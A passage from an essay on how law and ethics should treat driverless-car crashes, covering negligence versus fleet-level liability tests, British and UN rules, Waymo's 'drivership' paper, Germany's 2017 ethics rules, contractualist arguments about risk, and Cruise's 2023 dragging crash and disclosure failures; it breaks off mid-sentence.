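Neither question requires anyone to examine the software, because the reason for its mistake doesn't matter. The pedestrian's family has to prove that the light was red and that the car drove through it, and the car's own recordings will usually show both. A product liability case might need expert witnesses, who could cost more than the damages for a broken wrist. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available, but they consider ordinary negligence law cheaper and more efficient for everyday crashes.

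Koopman and Widen accept that a sudden brake failure can excuse a human driver, and courts have also excused drivers who fainted without warning. A company might argue that its software suffered a similar failure. Courts should reject this argument, because the software is the driver here and a driver's own misjudgment has never been an excuse. A sensor that breaks without warning is more like a failed brake, although the company would still have to explain why the car didn't stop safely.

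Obeying the rules would not be enough either. Koopman and Widen describe a crash, based on a real one in 2022, in which a robotaxi turned left at night across the path of a speeding car. The other car was in a lane marked for turning, so the robotaxi's software predicted that it would slow down and turn. Instead the car went straight, the robotaxi stopped in front of it, and several people were hurt. The robotaxi company blamed the other driver, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited for the speeding car to pass.

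They therefore want companies to show that their cars cause fewer crashes than people do and are involved in fewer crashes of every kind. If other drivers rear-end robotaxis twice as often as they rear-end other cars, the robotaxis are probably braking strangely, even if the driver behind is legally to blame each time.

Koopman would ask of each crash separately whether a driver could reasonably have avoided it. He counts behaviour as negligent if it could lead to a human driver losing their licence. This standard is narrower than the one courts use for damages, since a driver can be liable for a moment's inattention without losing their licence.

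### A good record and one bad crash

The main argument for this rule is that a human driver's good record may reduce the penalty for an offence but doesn't change whether the driver was at fault. Someone who has driven perfectly for 40 years is still responsible for running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get a "coupon for one free homicide", and they see no reason to treat a computer differently because it has cut deaths by half.

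This is convincing for compensation. The pedestrian's hospital bills are the same whoever was driving, and nobody would ask the pedestrian to pay them because the driver had been careful until then.

The proposal is less convincing for licences, because no person drives as much as a fleet. An average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so Waymo's 271 million driverless miles equal about 20,000 years of one person's driving. Nobody could keep a clean licence for that long, so if regulators added up penalty points across the fleet as they do for one person, even an excellent fleet would soon lose its licence. Koopman acknowledges that counting points is complicated when thousands of cars have in effect the same driver. Compensation doesn't have this problem, since 20,000 human drivers would also have to pay for each of their negligent crashes.

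### Abilities that machines lack, and crashes they avoid

A manufacturer could reply that holding software to a careful driver's conduct isn't equal treatment. A careful driver has a lifetime of common sense. Software lacks that, but it never gets tired and can watch every direction at once. Negligence law would penalise the manufacturer for the mistakes that only software makes and give it no credit for the many human mistakes that software avoids.

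Courts have never been very willing to excuse drivers for lack of ability, however. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was doing her best. Courts do make allowances for physical disability, but someone who can't see well enough to drive is careless to drive at all. A company that puts software on the road that can't yet reliably recognise a fire engine is in a similar position. Nobody has to ban its cars, but the company has a weak claim to be excused when one of them hits a fire engine.

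A better objection is that if paying for every negligent crash made driverless cars too expensive, people would keep driving themselves and more of them would die in crashes that the machines would have avoided. But Smith's rough estimate of a few cents a mile suggests that the cost is bearable. Even if it weren't, a government that wanted to save those lives could subsidise the service instead of denying compensation to the people the cars injure. Koopman and Widen accept that lawmakers could override injury law for driverless cars, but doubt that the public would welcome it.

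The human standard can also be too lenient. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road, and a car's laser sensors detect them 100 metres away, but the software doesn't brake. A careful human driver wouldn't have seen the pedestrian in time, so a simple comparison with a person would excuse the car. But American negligence law expects people with unusual skills to use them, and a court could likewise expect a car to use its superior sensors. Koopman would reach that result directly, because he asks whether the car did everything reasonable to avoid the crash.

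### The careful driver in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the careful driver as a standard for overall performance and, less obviously, for single manoeuvres. Most of the Act is not yet in force.

The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if the car can do so "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Both phrases describe how the car drives in general, and the second allows for occasional violations. The transport secretary must judge safety by a published statement of principles. Those principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles reach a "level of safety" at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and that the country's roads become safer than they would otherwise be. The government must also report every year on how authorised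 vehicles perform.

The transport secretary may suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, which is anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were in control. The secretary may also fine the responsible company, or order it to prevent similar infractions or compensate road users.

Driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver is already an offence in Britain, called careless driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this standard as the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Act therefore implicitly applies it to individual manoeuvres as well. A person who drove into a parked fire engine in daylight would probably have committed careless driving, so if a driverless car did the same, the government could penalise the company however good its fleet's record was. Under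 the Act, the government must assume that it can prove nothing about the imaginary driver's state of mind, which rules out offences that depend on intention but not careless driving.

The government may use these powers but doesn't have to, so a company with a good record could still hope for leniency.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out the draft statement of principles on 17 June. The public had until 9 September to comment, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). The ten principles mostly describe conduct, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adjusting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but left it out because early fleets will drive too few miles to show whether they have met it.

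The department expects that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is reasonable, but an examiner could easily have missed the rare fault that made Cruise's car hit a bus.

The department adds that the principles could help the government decide whether a car's driving in a particular collision fell below the standard and deserves a penalty. So under the draft, as under the Act, a car's general capability is assessed before it goes on the road, and individual crashes can be scrutinised afterwards.

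The draft also makes the average harder to rely on, because under it any comparison with human drivers should use people who are sober and attentive and who follow the rules. Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes compares its cars with all human drivers, so it wouldn't by itself show that the cars meet the British standard.

### Who pays the victim in Britain

In Britain, an injured person can usually get compensation without comparing the vehicle's conduct to a careful driver's. Under section 2 of an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it drove negligently or had a defect. The insurer pays less if the victim was partly responsible.

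The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else who was liable, including under product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. The dispute about the software then takes place between two companies, after the victim has the money. Nobody has tried this, because in June 2026 the government had not yet listed any vehicle under the 2018 Act, according to Allchorne and colleagues.

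British law also addresses Koopman and Widen's example of the sleeping owner. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The Act's official notes describe the regulated companies as taking on that liability instead.

The British government's power to order compensation could be useful where nobody is hurt, because an ordinary negligence claim needs an injury or some other loss. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, none of which definitely led to an injury. The British government could order a company to make up for "inconvenience or annoyance" to road users, including emergency crews, if the car had committed an infraction.

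### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to the Department for Transport, the draft regulation required, "as a general concept", safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver.

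This is a standard for overall performance. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that they meet it, as UN News (2026) reported. They also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring their cars after approval. The rules cover vehicle approval, and national law still determines who pays after a crash.

### Waymo's account of good driving

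Waymo usually defends its cars with crash counts, but its researchers have also tried to define good driving without them. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), written by four Waymo researchers and three academics, calls good driving "drivership". In the paper's account, a good driver does what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do.

The paper bases good driving on what people think drivers ought to do, rather than on what they are used to seeing. For example, everyone expects some drivers to be drunk, but almost everyone thinks that no driver should be. The paper also leaves room for behaviour that most people don't yet demand but that would improve the roads, such as leaving the freeway after a minor collision rather than stopping on the shoulder.

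The word "can" limits the standard to what is physically possible. An average car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a car stop in 75 feet, but one that takes 175 feet is not good enough.

Waymo uses computer models of good drivers to turn this into tests. One, called NIEON, represents a sober person who is looking at the danger, and engineers compare its reactions with the car's. Another estimates how much a manoeuvre would surprise other road users, because surprises often start conflicts. Such models are hard to get right. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a test of two other models that an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping had used to represent careful drivers. Compared with real people, one reacted too late and the other too early.

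The paper agrees with Koopman and Widen that conduct matters apart from its results. A car can drive badly without hitting anyone. It can also be in a severe crash while driving properly, and in that case, according to the paper, the risk may still be reasonable.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues differ from Koopman and Widen on broken traffic rules. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest that a company could set acceptably low rates for particular events and monitor whether its cars stay below them. One car running a red light might then fall within the limit, but Koopman and Widen would still hold the company responsible for it. Both can be right, because a company needs a rate to decide whether its software is ready, while a person hit by one of its cars needs to know whether the company is responsible for that crash.

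Koopman also considers NIEON too simple, because it begins only once a conflict is visible. It doesn't cover whether the car should already have slowed down among unpredictable pedestrians. Waymo's defence of the car that hit a child in Santa Monica left out the same issue. The surprise model wouldn't address it either, since a car passing a school at 17 mph doesn't surprise anyone.

### Where the two tests disagree

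The firefighter hit by a driverless car in daylight would have a simple case under a crash-level test. A person who drove into a parked fire engine would be negligent, so the company would have to pay. Under Geistfeld's fleet-level test, the fleet would pass and the firefighter would get no compensation unless a court called the failure a malfunction.

Now suppose the car is passing a parked van at a careful 20 mph when a child runs out 15 feet ahead. The car brakes at once but still hits the child, as any driver would have. Under the crash-level test, the company owes nothing. Under the fleet-level test, it owes nothing if the fleet passes. If the fleet fails, the software is defective and, as Wagner's version implies, the company may have to pay for this crash too.

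| | Crash-level test | Fleet-level test, fleet passes | Fleet-level test, fleet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a parked fire engine | Company pays | Company pays nothing | Company pays |
| Car hits a child whom no driver could have avoided | Company pays nothing | Company pays nothing | Company pays |

The tests also give companies different reasons to improve. In the region where human drivers would kill 100 people a year, the machines killed 40, of whom 25 would have died with any driver. A worse fleet might kill 60, including the same 25. Under the crash-level test, the better fleet's company pays for 15 deaths and the worse one's for 35, so a company saves money with each avoidable death it prevents. Under the fleet-level test, the better fleet's company pays for none and the worse one's for all 60, so a company whose fleet meets the threshold saves nothing by preventing more deaths.

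The crash-level test does not help the 25, so it matters that Koopman and Widen would keep product liability alongside it. Under product liability, the child's family could still argue that a reasonably designed machine would have passed the van at 10 mph.

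## Fairness to the people harmed: Germany's 2017 ethics rules and the arguments behind them

Injury law determines who pays after a crash, but not whether it was fair to allow the machine on the road when everyone involved knew it would kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave an early official answer to that question in 2017. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

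Two of the commission's 20 rules are hard to combine. Rule 2 requires a positive risk balance. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, and also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't.

In the region where human drivers would kill 100 people a year and machines would kill 40, the machines easily satisfy rule 2. But the net gain of 60 lives comes from subtracting the 15 new victims from the 75 people spared, which looks very much like offsetting, and some of the 15 may be bystanders.

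The commission based its ban on sacrifice partly on a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court about a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. When a car hits a road crew it failed to recognise, nobody is using the crew to save others. So licensing the fleet isn't a sacrifice in the court's sense, even though the regulator can predict that there will be victims.

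The commission argued that engineers may program cars to minimise the number of victims if this reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The programming is then in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk for everyone. It was discussing crashes that a car can't avoid, but the argument applies at least as well to licensing the cars, since the future victims are even harder to identify at that stage.

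This argument doesn't cover a group whose own risk rises, so a positive risk balance isn't enough for the argument to hold. Taken literally, "in equal measure" is too strict, because even vaccines and seat belts help some people more than others. A more sensible reading is that everyone's risk must fall.

### The argument from total harm

The simplest defence of the machines is that 60 fewer people die each year, so each month of delay means five more deaths in the region. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce the risk.

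People who defend the machines in this way can add that we give the 15 too much attention. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines two chemicals, each affecting 1,000 people. The first gives five of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify its victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. Societies usually spend far more to save people they can identify, although the suffering seems the same, and Hansson thinks this preference is not easy to defend.

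Inhuman failures resemble the first chemical because their victims are much easier to identify than the people the machines save. This is a good reason to distrust our reactions to strange crashes.

Bhargava and Berkey go further in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that driving yourself would be wrong if fully automated cars were as easy to obtain as ordinary ones, cost about the same, were just as useful and put other people at less risk. This is because, like driving drunk, it would put others at significantly higher risk for little or no benefit. They would count even a 5 or 10 percent higher risk as significant. In their view, the pleasure of driving would be no better an excuse than the pleasure of drinking, though people could still drive on private tracks.

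They also argue that the state could eventually ban the sale of new ordinary cars for public roads because, as with vaccination, one person's choice affects how well everyone else is protected. They cite estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of cars and 21,700 at 90 percent, which is about 20 times as many lives for nine times as many automated cars.

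The German commission rejected this kind of compulsion. It held that a general improvement in safety cannot by itself justify making people use automated cars, and that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. Bhargava and Berkey make the good point in reply that nobody defends drunk driving as an exercise of freedom.

But the two cases in their comparison differ in who is put at risk. A drunk driver endangers nearly everyone nearby. Someone who drives instead of using a machine increases the risk to most people, but may reduce it for a road worker whom the machines often fail to recognise.

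The argument from total harm is harder to defend when the harm falls on any such group. If all 40 people killed by machines lived in one village, the total would be the same as if they were scattered across the region. A defender can count the village's fear and grief as additional harms, but enough lives saved elsewhere would still outweigh them.

### Whether each person could reject the policy

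Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory (not the Scanlon who studied Waymo's crash rates), treats an action as wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to individuals, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann no matter how many people would get headaches.

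Risk complicates this, because the size of a person's complaint depends on when we measure it. Before a policy begins, each person has a small chance of dying. Afterwards, a few people are dead. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging the policy beforehand. Rüger explains the argument through one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we choose one of these vaccines:

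| | What it does |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death |
| Vaccine 3 | Fully protects 999,000 children but cannot save 1,000 others, whose names we know |

About 1,000 children die with either the second or the third vaccine. If we judge by outcomes, both are worse than the first, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick would choose the second vaccine over the first. If Ann were the only child, and we cared only about her, we would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to save her leg. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them. We couldn't say that to the 1,000 children we knew the third vaccine would fail.

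Suppose a million people live in the region with the driverless cars, and all face the same risk. Replacing the human drivers cuts each person's yearly chance of death from 100 to 40 in a million. On Frick's view, everyone has a reason to accept the machines in advance, including the 15 who will die because of them.

If we judge by outcomes, each of the 15 could say "I would be alive if you had kept human drivers," but if the region does keep them, 75 other people can make an equally strong complaint. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equal complaints, so this version of contractualism permits the machines too. It rules out the second vaccine only because refusing that vaccine would leave people with a paralysed leg, whereas keeping human drivers would lead to more deaths.

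The state licenses human drivers too, knowing roughly how many people they will kill. One could object that it is newly exposing the 15 to machines, while the 75 die in ordinary traffic, but this difference doesn't matter when the state also has a part in ordinary traffic.

The 15 could still have some valid complaints. A good policy doesn't excuse a company that tested its software carelessly, and having a reason to accept a risk doesn't mean they should have to go without help after an injury.

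### How much we have to find out beforehand

Rüger objects that judging policies in advance gives too much importance to ignorance. In one example, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box has ordinary glass, and if he shoots at it, the person inside will die. The other 25 have thick glass that stops bullets, but if he shoots at them, flying debris will permanently disfigure everyone inside. You have to choose between the one box and the 25, or he will kill all the hostages.

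If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, a contractualist would save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Rüger scores death at 0, disfigurement at 9.5 and full health at 10. Shooting at the last box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. On Frick's view, you would therefore let the person in the last box die only because nobody can see who it is, which Rüger thinks shouldn't matter.

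The same problem arises with machines whose flaws endanger a group that nobody has identified. In the earlier X-ray example, the software makes a missed fracture less likely for the average patient, so every patient seems to have a reason to accept it. Then an audit shows that the software makes a missed fracture ten times as likely for patients with abnormal bone. Those patients had abnormal bone all along, but a manufacturer that never did the audit could go on saying that its product was in everyone's interest.

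Frick partly answers this by accepting ignorance as an excuse only when finding out who will be harmed would cost more than we can reasonably be expected to spend. So the manufacturer can't argue that the machine is to everyone's advantage until it has made a reasonable effort to find people for whom it is worse. For a car, that would include checking how it behaves around road crews and parked fire engines, which is cheap. Frick's answer helps less with a flaw that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances, but the manufacturer's ignorance is also easier to excuse in that case.

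### When the new victims are all roadside workers

So far everyone in the region has faced the same risk. Suppose instead that all 15 new victims are roadside workers, such as paving crews, tow-truck drivers and firefighters. Human drivers would have killed five such workers a year, and the machines spare those five. There are 10,000 roadside workers among the million people:

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with machines | Change in each person's yearly risk |
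|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside workers | 5 | 15 | Up by 100 in 100,000 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 25 | Down by about 7 in 100,000 |
| Whole region | 100 | 40 | Down by 6 in 100,000 on average |

The total is as good as before, but the workers' risk has tripled. This is a risk transfer, which Koopman and Widen want to limit. The machines are no longer in everyone's interest, so the German commission's vaccination argument does not apply to the workers. On Frick's view, a worker can also reject the machines, because the increase in each worker's risk is about 14 times the reduction in anyone else's.

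The outcome-based version of contractualism still permits the machines, because 15 deaths are fewer than 75. This is odd, since philosophers usually criticise that version for forbidding too much, but here it is the more permissive of the two.

Frick's view can also give too little weight to the number of lives saved. In another of his examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, who faces certain death, although the safety work would save two lives on average. According to Rüger, Frick concedes that with 1,000 other miners, when the safety work would save 20 lives on average, his view goes too far and some other moral principle has to override it. The machines save a net 60 lives, so Frick might have to make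 the same concession about them.

Some philosophers of risk are stricter, holding that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic may pass this test, because the people it puts at risk also travel by road and receive goods delivered by road. Roadside workers benefit too, but with human drivers they would get the same benefits at a third of the risk.

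In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey takes a position between these. He thinks cars should distribute the risks of the road equally unless there is a compelling moral reason not to, and that reducing total harm is usually such a reason, even if some people don't benefit. But he also suggests that people in cars should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because people in cars choose an activity that endangers others. Roadside workers on foot would have the same claim to protection. The German commission had such people in mind when it said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

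Berkey was writing about how cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. In one of his examples, a bus carrying 31 people swerves into an automated car's lane on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus has about a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff. If the car hits the cliff wall instead, its only passenger has about a 10 percent chance of dying. A car that always protected its passenger would stay in its lane. Berkey worries that such cars would shift risk from rich people to poorer ones, who would still be driving themselves. Selling rides rather than cars may spread the benefits more widely, but it doesn't help someone who works in the road.

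Inhuman failures don't involve this kind of choice, but engineers still distribute risk when they set how readily a car brakes. Braking on weak evidence protects the worker ahead at some risk to the passengers. If this setting and one that brakes less readily cause the same total harm, Berkey's principle favours protecting the worker.

The region also has more than two options. Suppose the machines would kill three workers a year instead of 15 if they slowed to 15 mph near all roadworks. Everyone's risk would then be lower than with human drivers, and some journeys would take a few minutes longer. According to Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the philosopher Yunmeng Cai argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. The workers could reject the faster cars on that ground.

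The choice is hardest when no such measure exists and the region must either triple the workers' risk or forgo saving 60 lives a year. I don't expect this to happen often, because engineers who know that a flaw endangers one recognisable group also know where to slow the cars down or keep them away. If it did happen, the number of lives saved would probably justify using the machines, but the workers would have a strong claim to extra protection and to leaving the job without losing income.

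### Whether the strangeness of an error matters in itself

Suppose two fleets each kill 15 people a year who would otherwise have lived, the first by misjudging difficult merges and the second by driving into parked fire engines. The victims come from the same groups, the companies took equal care, and neither fault can be fixed without causing more deaths. It is hard to think of a complaint that only the second fleet's victims have, since both fleets' victims lost their lives and faced the same risk beforehand.

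Real fleets are never this similar, and a strange error is usually a sign of something else that matters. If a car can't recognise a fire engine, the company may not have tested it properly. The fault may also be easy to prevent, since engineers can reproduce it on a test track. Strange errors also often harm particular groups, such as road crews or patients with abnormal bone.

Strange errors also make precautions fail. A road crew puts out cones and wears reflective jackets because human drivers respond to them. If a machine doesn't respond to the cones, the workers lose a way to protect themselves and may not know it. This complaint is serious, but it is about losing control over a risk, and it would disappear if the crew knew of an equally easy way to make the machine stop.

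The best case for giving the strangeness of a failure some weight of its own comes from the debate over vaccination. Some people think the state may not force anyone to accept one kind of risk in order to avoid a larger risk of another kind. Bhargava and Berkey don't find this a persuasive objection to compulsory vaccination, and they say it couldn't apply to automated cars anyway, because passengers would face only "reduced risks of the same kind". Failures that a competent driver would avoid put that claim in doubt, because a careful driver who would never hit a fire engine is being asked to accept a new risk of dying in that kind of crash.

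Whether this is a new kind of risk depends on how it is described. Hitting a fire engine because the software ignored it is a new kind of error, but it exposes people to the familiar risk of dying in a car crash. A vaccine's side effects, by contrast, can be medically quite different from the disease. The objection also seems to be mainly about compulsion, so it has little force when someone chooses to ride in a robotaxi and more when the person at risk is a firefighter who never chose to be near one.

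The contractualist Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer discusses, says that people can also object to a principle because of what it allows others to do, apart from the consequences. This explains why drunk driving seems worse than an honest misjudgment that does the same damage. Software can't show disregard for other people as a drunk driver does, but its engineers can. If they were careful, a bizarre error by the car may involve less wrongdoing than a driver's glance at a phone. If they knew that the car ignored fire engines and released it anyway, the victim of a resulting crash can object to that decision, whether the crash looked ordinary or strange.

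So a strange error is a reason to investigate, and often evidence of something unfair, but I don't think the strangeness makes the death itself worse.

### What the victims are owed

The German commission called it wrong "without exception" for automated vehicles to kill or seriously injure people, but it did not hold manufacturers responsible for every death. It compared them to airbag makers. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the maker isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk.

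This leaves some victims wronged, with nobody obliged to compensate them. Endörfer argues that this is callous, using the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses his arm when a piece falls off an airliner. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hit, or pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give Jeb nothing more. Before anyone is hit, both schemes are worth an average of 50 cents per person. If the airlines raised the advance payment to $1, everyone who cared only about the average result would have a reason to prefer it. But it would plainly be wrong to tell Jeb, after his injury, that he had already received his dollar.

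The point applies to driverless cars with little change. A company could tell an injured firefighter that she had already received her compensation through safer roads. Safer roads may be a good reason to license the cars, but they don't pay for her care or replace her wages.

Someone who judges policies beforehand could reply that we all have a duty to help people in serious trouble, whether or not anyone wronged them. Endörfer answers that if this duty only gets Jeb to a hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires enough help to make up for his injury, judging by outcomes would permit air travel too, and judging beforehand loses its main advantage. One could also reply that most people dislike large losses and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer thinks a somewhat larger payment in advance would overcome that preference, which seems right for a one-in-a-million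 risk.

A better answer is to use the risks beforehand to decide whether to allow the cars, and the outcome to decide what to do for the people they injure. This answer is weaker for deaths, because money can't compensate someone who has died. In those cases the lower risk has to justify the policy by itself, and payment to the family is owed in addition.

Endörfer notes that we may also owe Jeb an apology, or at least a proper regard for what happened to him. A driver who hits someone can apologise in person and say what went wrong. After a driverless crash, usually only the company has the recordings and can explain the software's mistake, so it has a stronger duty to explain than most drivers do. Money can't replace that explanation. A confidential settlement may satisfy a family's claim, but it doesn't tell other fire crews what went wrong.

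The company's lawyers will reasonably object that a frank explanation could be used against it in court, but an independent investigator can provide the explanation instead. The German commission wanted a public agency to study crashes and said the public was entitled to information about the technology. American law already keeps federal accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so an investigation need not decide who pays.

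The commission also said that manufacturers must keep monitoring their systems after delivery and improve them where this is possible and reasonable. A repair comes too late for the person who was hurt, but it can protect the next person in the same position. Some repairs, though, would injure more people than they saved. In those cases the company should leave the software alone, but it still owes the victim's family an explanation.

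## Public acceptance: survey experiments and the end of Cruise's robotaxi service

A Cruise robotaxi was involved in a serious crash in October 2023, and the company left the worst part out of most of its explanations. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, and its robotaxi business was over by the end of 2024. Cruise's conduct after the crash makes it hard to tell from this case whether the public would forgive a machine for a mistake no person would make, and the survey evidence is mixed.

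### What the car did

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

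*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car started to pull out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone 100 feet, but her trapped body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

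The first impact and the dragging need separate judgments. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, because the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. She entered it 0.78 seconds before impact, which is too little time for most people to react, so an attentive driver might well have hit her too. But a careful driver might have slowed earlier on seeing a woman stranded in the next lane. The Cruise car had sped up while she was crossing in front of it.

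The dragging is a much clearer case of an inhuman failure. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan would have hurt her even if a human had been driving the Cruise car, so she was a new victim only for the harm that the Cruise car added.

The car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests it should have. Cruise's remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

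### What Cruise disclosed

Before the crash, Cruise had publicized a figure of 54 percent fewer collisions over a million driverless miles, and in July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Humans are terrible drivers". After the crash, it said this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's disclosures, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the state commission that regulates paid rides. By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, as did more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned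 the dragging. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the Cruise car reached the woman.

Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives were preoccupied with correcting them. They were entitled to correct the stories, but the company kept giving the press its own partial account after it knew what its car had done.

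The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had intended to mislead them. Smith pointed out on the Stanford CIS site that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm interviewed none of the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's more lenient account. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

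### Whether the failure or the concealment ended the service

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition.

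The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. It also said it had learned about the dragging from another agency, so it discovered the dragging and Cruise's omission of it at the same time. The timing therefore doesn't show how much each reason contributed to the suspension.

Other companies' incidents give some idea of what each reason might have done alone. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona suspended the company's testing although nobody had accused it of hiding the crash, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. A failure alone can therefore be enough to halt a company's testing. Waymo kept its city service after its cars passed school buses and hit a child, but those incidents did far less harm.

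The dragging alone would probably have led to a recall and a pause. The concealment made it much harder for Cruise to resume service, because a regulator has to rely on the company's own data to know whether a repair has worked. The closure came more than a year later and is even harder to attribute to the dragging or the concealment. By then, General Motors had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, and Waymo had kept growing while Cruise's cars were off the road.

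Regulators and an owner made these decisions, not passengers or voters. For what the public would tolerate, we have to look at surveys.

### How much safer people want the machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, compared their answers with those of 549 people in South Korea. Each person considered either human drivers or self-driving cars, and said how acceptable various death rates would be, from one person in 1,000 a year to one in 10 million. The researchers calculated that for the same share of people to accept them, self-driving cars had to be 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea.

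The ratios for injuries were lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would meet both ratios.

But the same answers also imply that human driving is unacceptable:

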